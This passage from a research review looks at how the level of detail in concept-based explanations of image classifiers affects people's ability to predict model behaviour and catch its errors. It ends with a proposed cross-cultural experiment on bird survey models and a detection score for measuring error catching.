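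Some students found latents connected with many wrong answers, but the extracts were too short to show whether the model had made a mistake or someone had put the article in the wrong category. An overseer who finds a concept that goes with errors still needs enough context to judge each case. Kerrigan and colleagues did not measure how many errors the students found or how well they could predict the model's answers, and they acknowledge that they didn't test the tool with people who are new to SAEs.

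### When explanations make errors harder to catch

Ma discusses experiments on error detection, but none of them varied the level of the concepts. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's suggestion whether or not it was right, and did not improve the joint performance of people and AI. In another, on apartment prices, people who could see the workings of a simple model were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much information.

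These results are a reason to worry about easy labels as well as difficult ones. A volunteer who reads "bird" may accept the model's decision quickly because the word is familiar and sounds right. "House sparrow" might be even more persuasive, since a specific reason can sound as if someone has checked it. Either effect could make an explanation good for prediction but bad for catching errors. We can't tell from preference ratings which effect is stronger, and people are poor judges of their own understanding. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, people who explored a system without guidance often didn't realise how incomplete their understanding was until they saw their test results.

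### An experiment to compare the four views

None of the studies in this section varied concept granularity together with users' expertise and culture. An experiment that did so would need models with known behaviour, because a label can only help if it fits what the model does. Researchers could train five survey models that each keep something different: all birds, only sparrows, all passerines, any perched bird, or small brown things on thin supports.

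Participants would see one of five kinds of explanation. The examples are for the last of these models, when it keeps a picture of a brown bird on a fence.

| Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Everyday basic word, with a button for more detail | "Bird" |
| Fitted to the person and the decision | "Small and brown, on a fence; might not be a bird" |
| The model's own units | "Brown texture", "thin horizontal edge" |
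| New word | "Ferch", after studying examples |
| No words | Ten other pictures that the model kept |

The basic word is misleading here, as it would be if a designer always used the everyday name for what is in the picture. The button tests whether people notice that they need more. Example pictures are a better comparison than no explanation, since they did almost as well as concepts in the scene experiment. Everyone should have the same time to study the explanations beforehand, and the wording should be similar in length where possible. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the problem of mixing level with quantity.

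The participants would be birdwatchers and beginners from the Chicago area and from Guatemala, and the pictures would show birds from both places. A naming test would measure how much each person knows.

Participants would first predict whether a model will keep each of 40 new pictures. In a second task, they would see 40 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and either accept each one or send it to someone else for checking. The pictures in this task would be blurred copies of sharp originals, because people could spot a glove in a sharp picture without the explanation. For half of the decisions the survey would be counting all birds, and for the other half only house sparrows, so that the same explanation has to serve different decisions. Participants would say which explanation they preferred only at the end.

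The share of errors that people catch is not enough to measure error detection, since a person who sends everything for checking would catch them all. A simple alternative is

D = H − F

where H is the share of wrong decisions that a person sends for checking and F is the share of correct decisions that she sends. Someone who sends 16 of the 20 wrong decisions and 8 of the 20 correct ones scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Someone who sends 12 wrong decisions and 2 correct ones scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, although she caught fewer errors. A survey that can't afford to miss anything might give H more weight.

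Each of the four views predicts a different pattern.

| View | Result it predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday basic level | Basic words do at least as well as the others in every group, because people ask for detail when they need it | People accept "bird" without pressing the button and miss errors |
| Fitted to the person and decision | The best wording changes with the reader and the survey's purpose | One fixed kind of explanation is best for everyone |
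| The model's own units | People detect the most errors with the units, even if they dislike them | The units don't improve D, even for birdwatchers |
| New words | After practice, "ferch" works better than a description of the same boundary | The description works just as well after practice |

Culture should matter most where a word and its translation cover different things, so some of the pictures should show bats, which the Itza' word for "bird" includes. A made-up word might reduce the difference in predictions between the two places, because everyone would learn it from the same examples. If the difference remained, people would probably be generalising from the examples differently, and translating the label more carefully wouldn't help.

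The experiment would have to be much larger than most of those above. In the scene experiment, the standard deviation of prediction accuracy was about 24 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 90 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points, and about 360 in each to detect one of 5 points. They would need fewer people if each person tried all five kinds of explanation, each with a different model and in a random order, because they could then compare each person's scores across the five kinds.

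A smaller version would be a good start. Ramaswamy and colleagues have published the code for their interface, so other researchers could keep the list at 8 concepts and change only the level, from "furniture" to "chair" to "armchair". They would have to recalculate the weights at each level and include pictures for which the explanation and the model disagree. They should also record people's own predictions, since recall would be misleading. People can notice furniture in a room more easily than an armchair, so the broad list could score higher on recall even if it gave them a worse idea of what the model will do.
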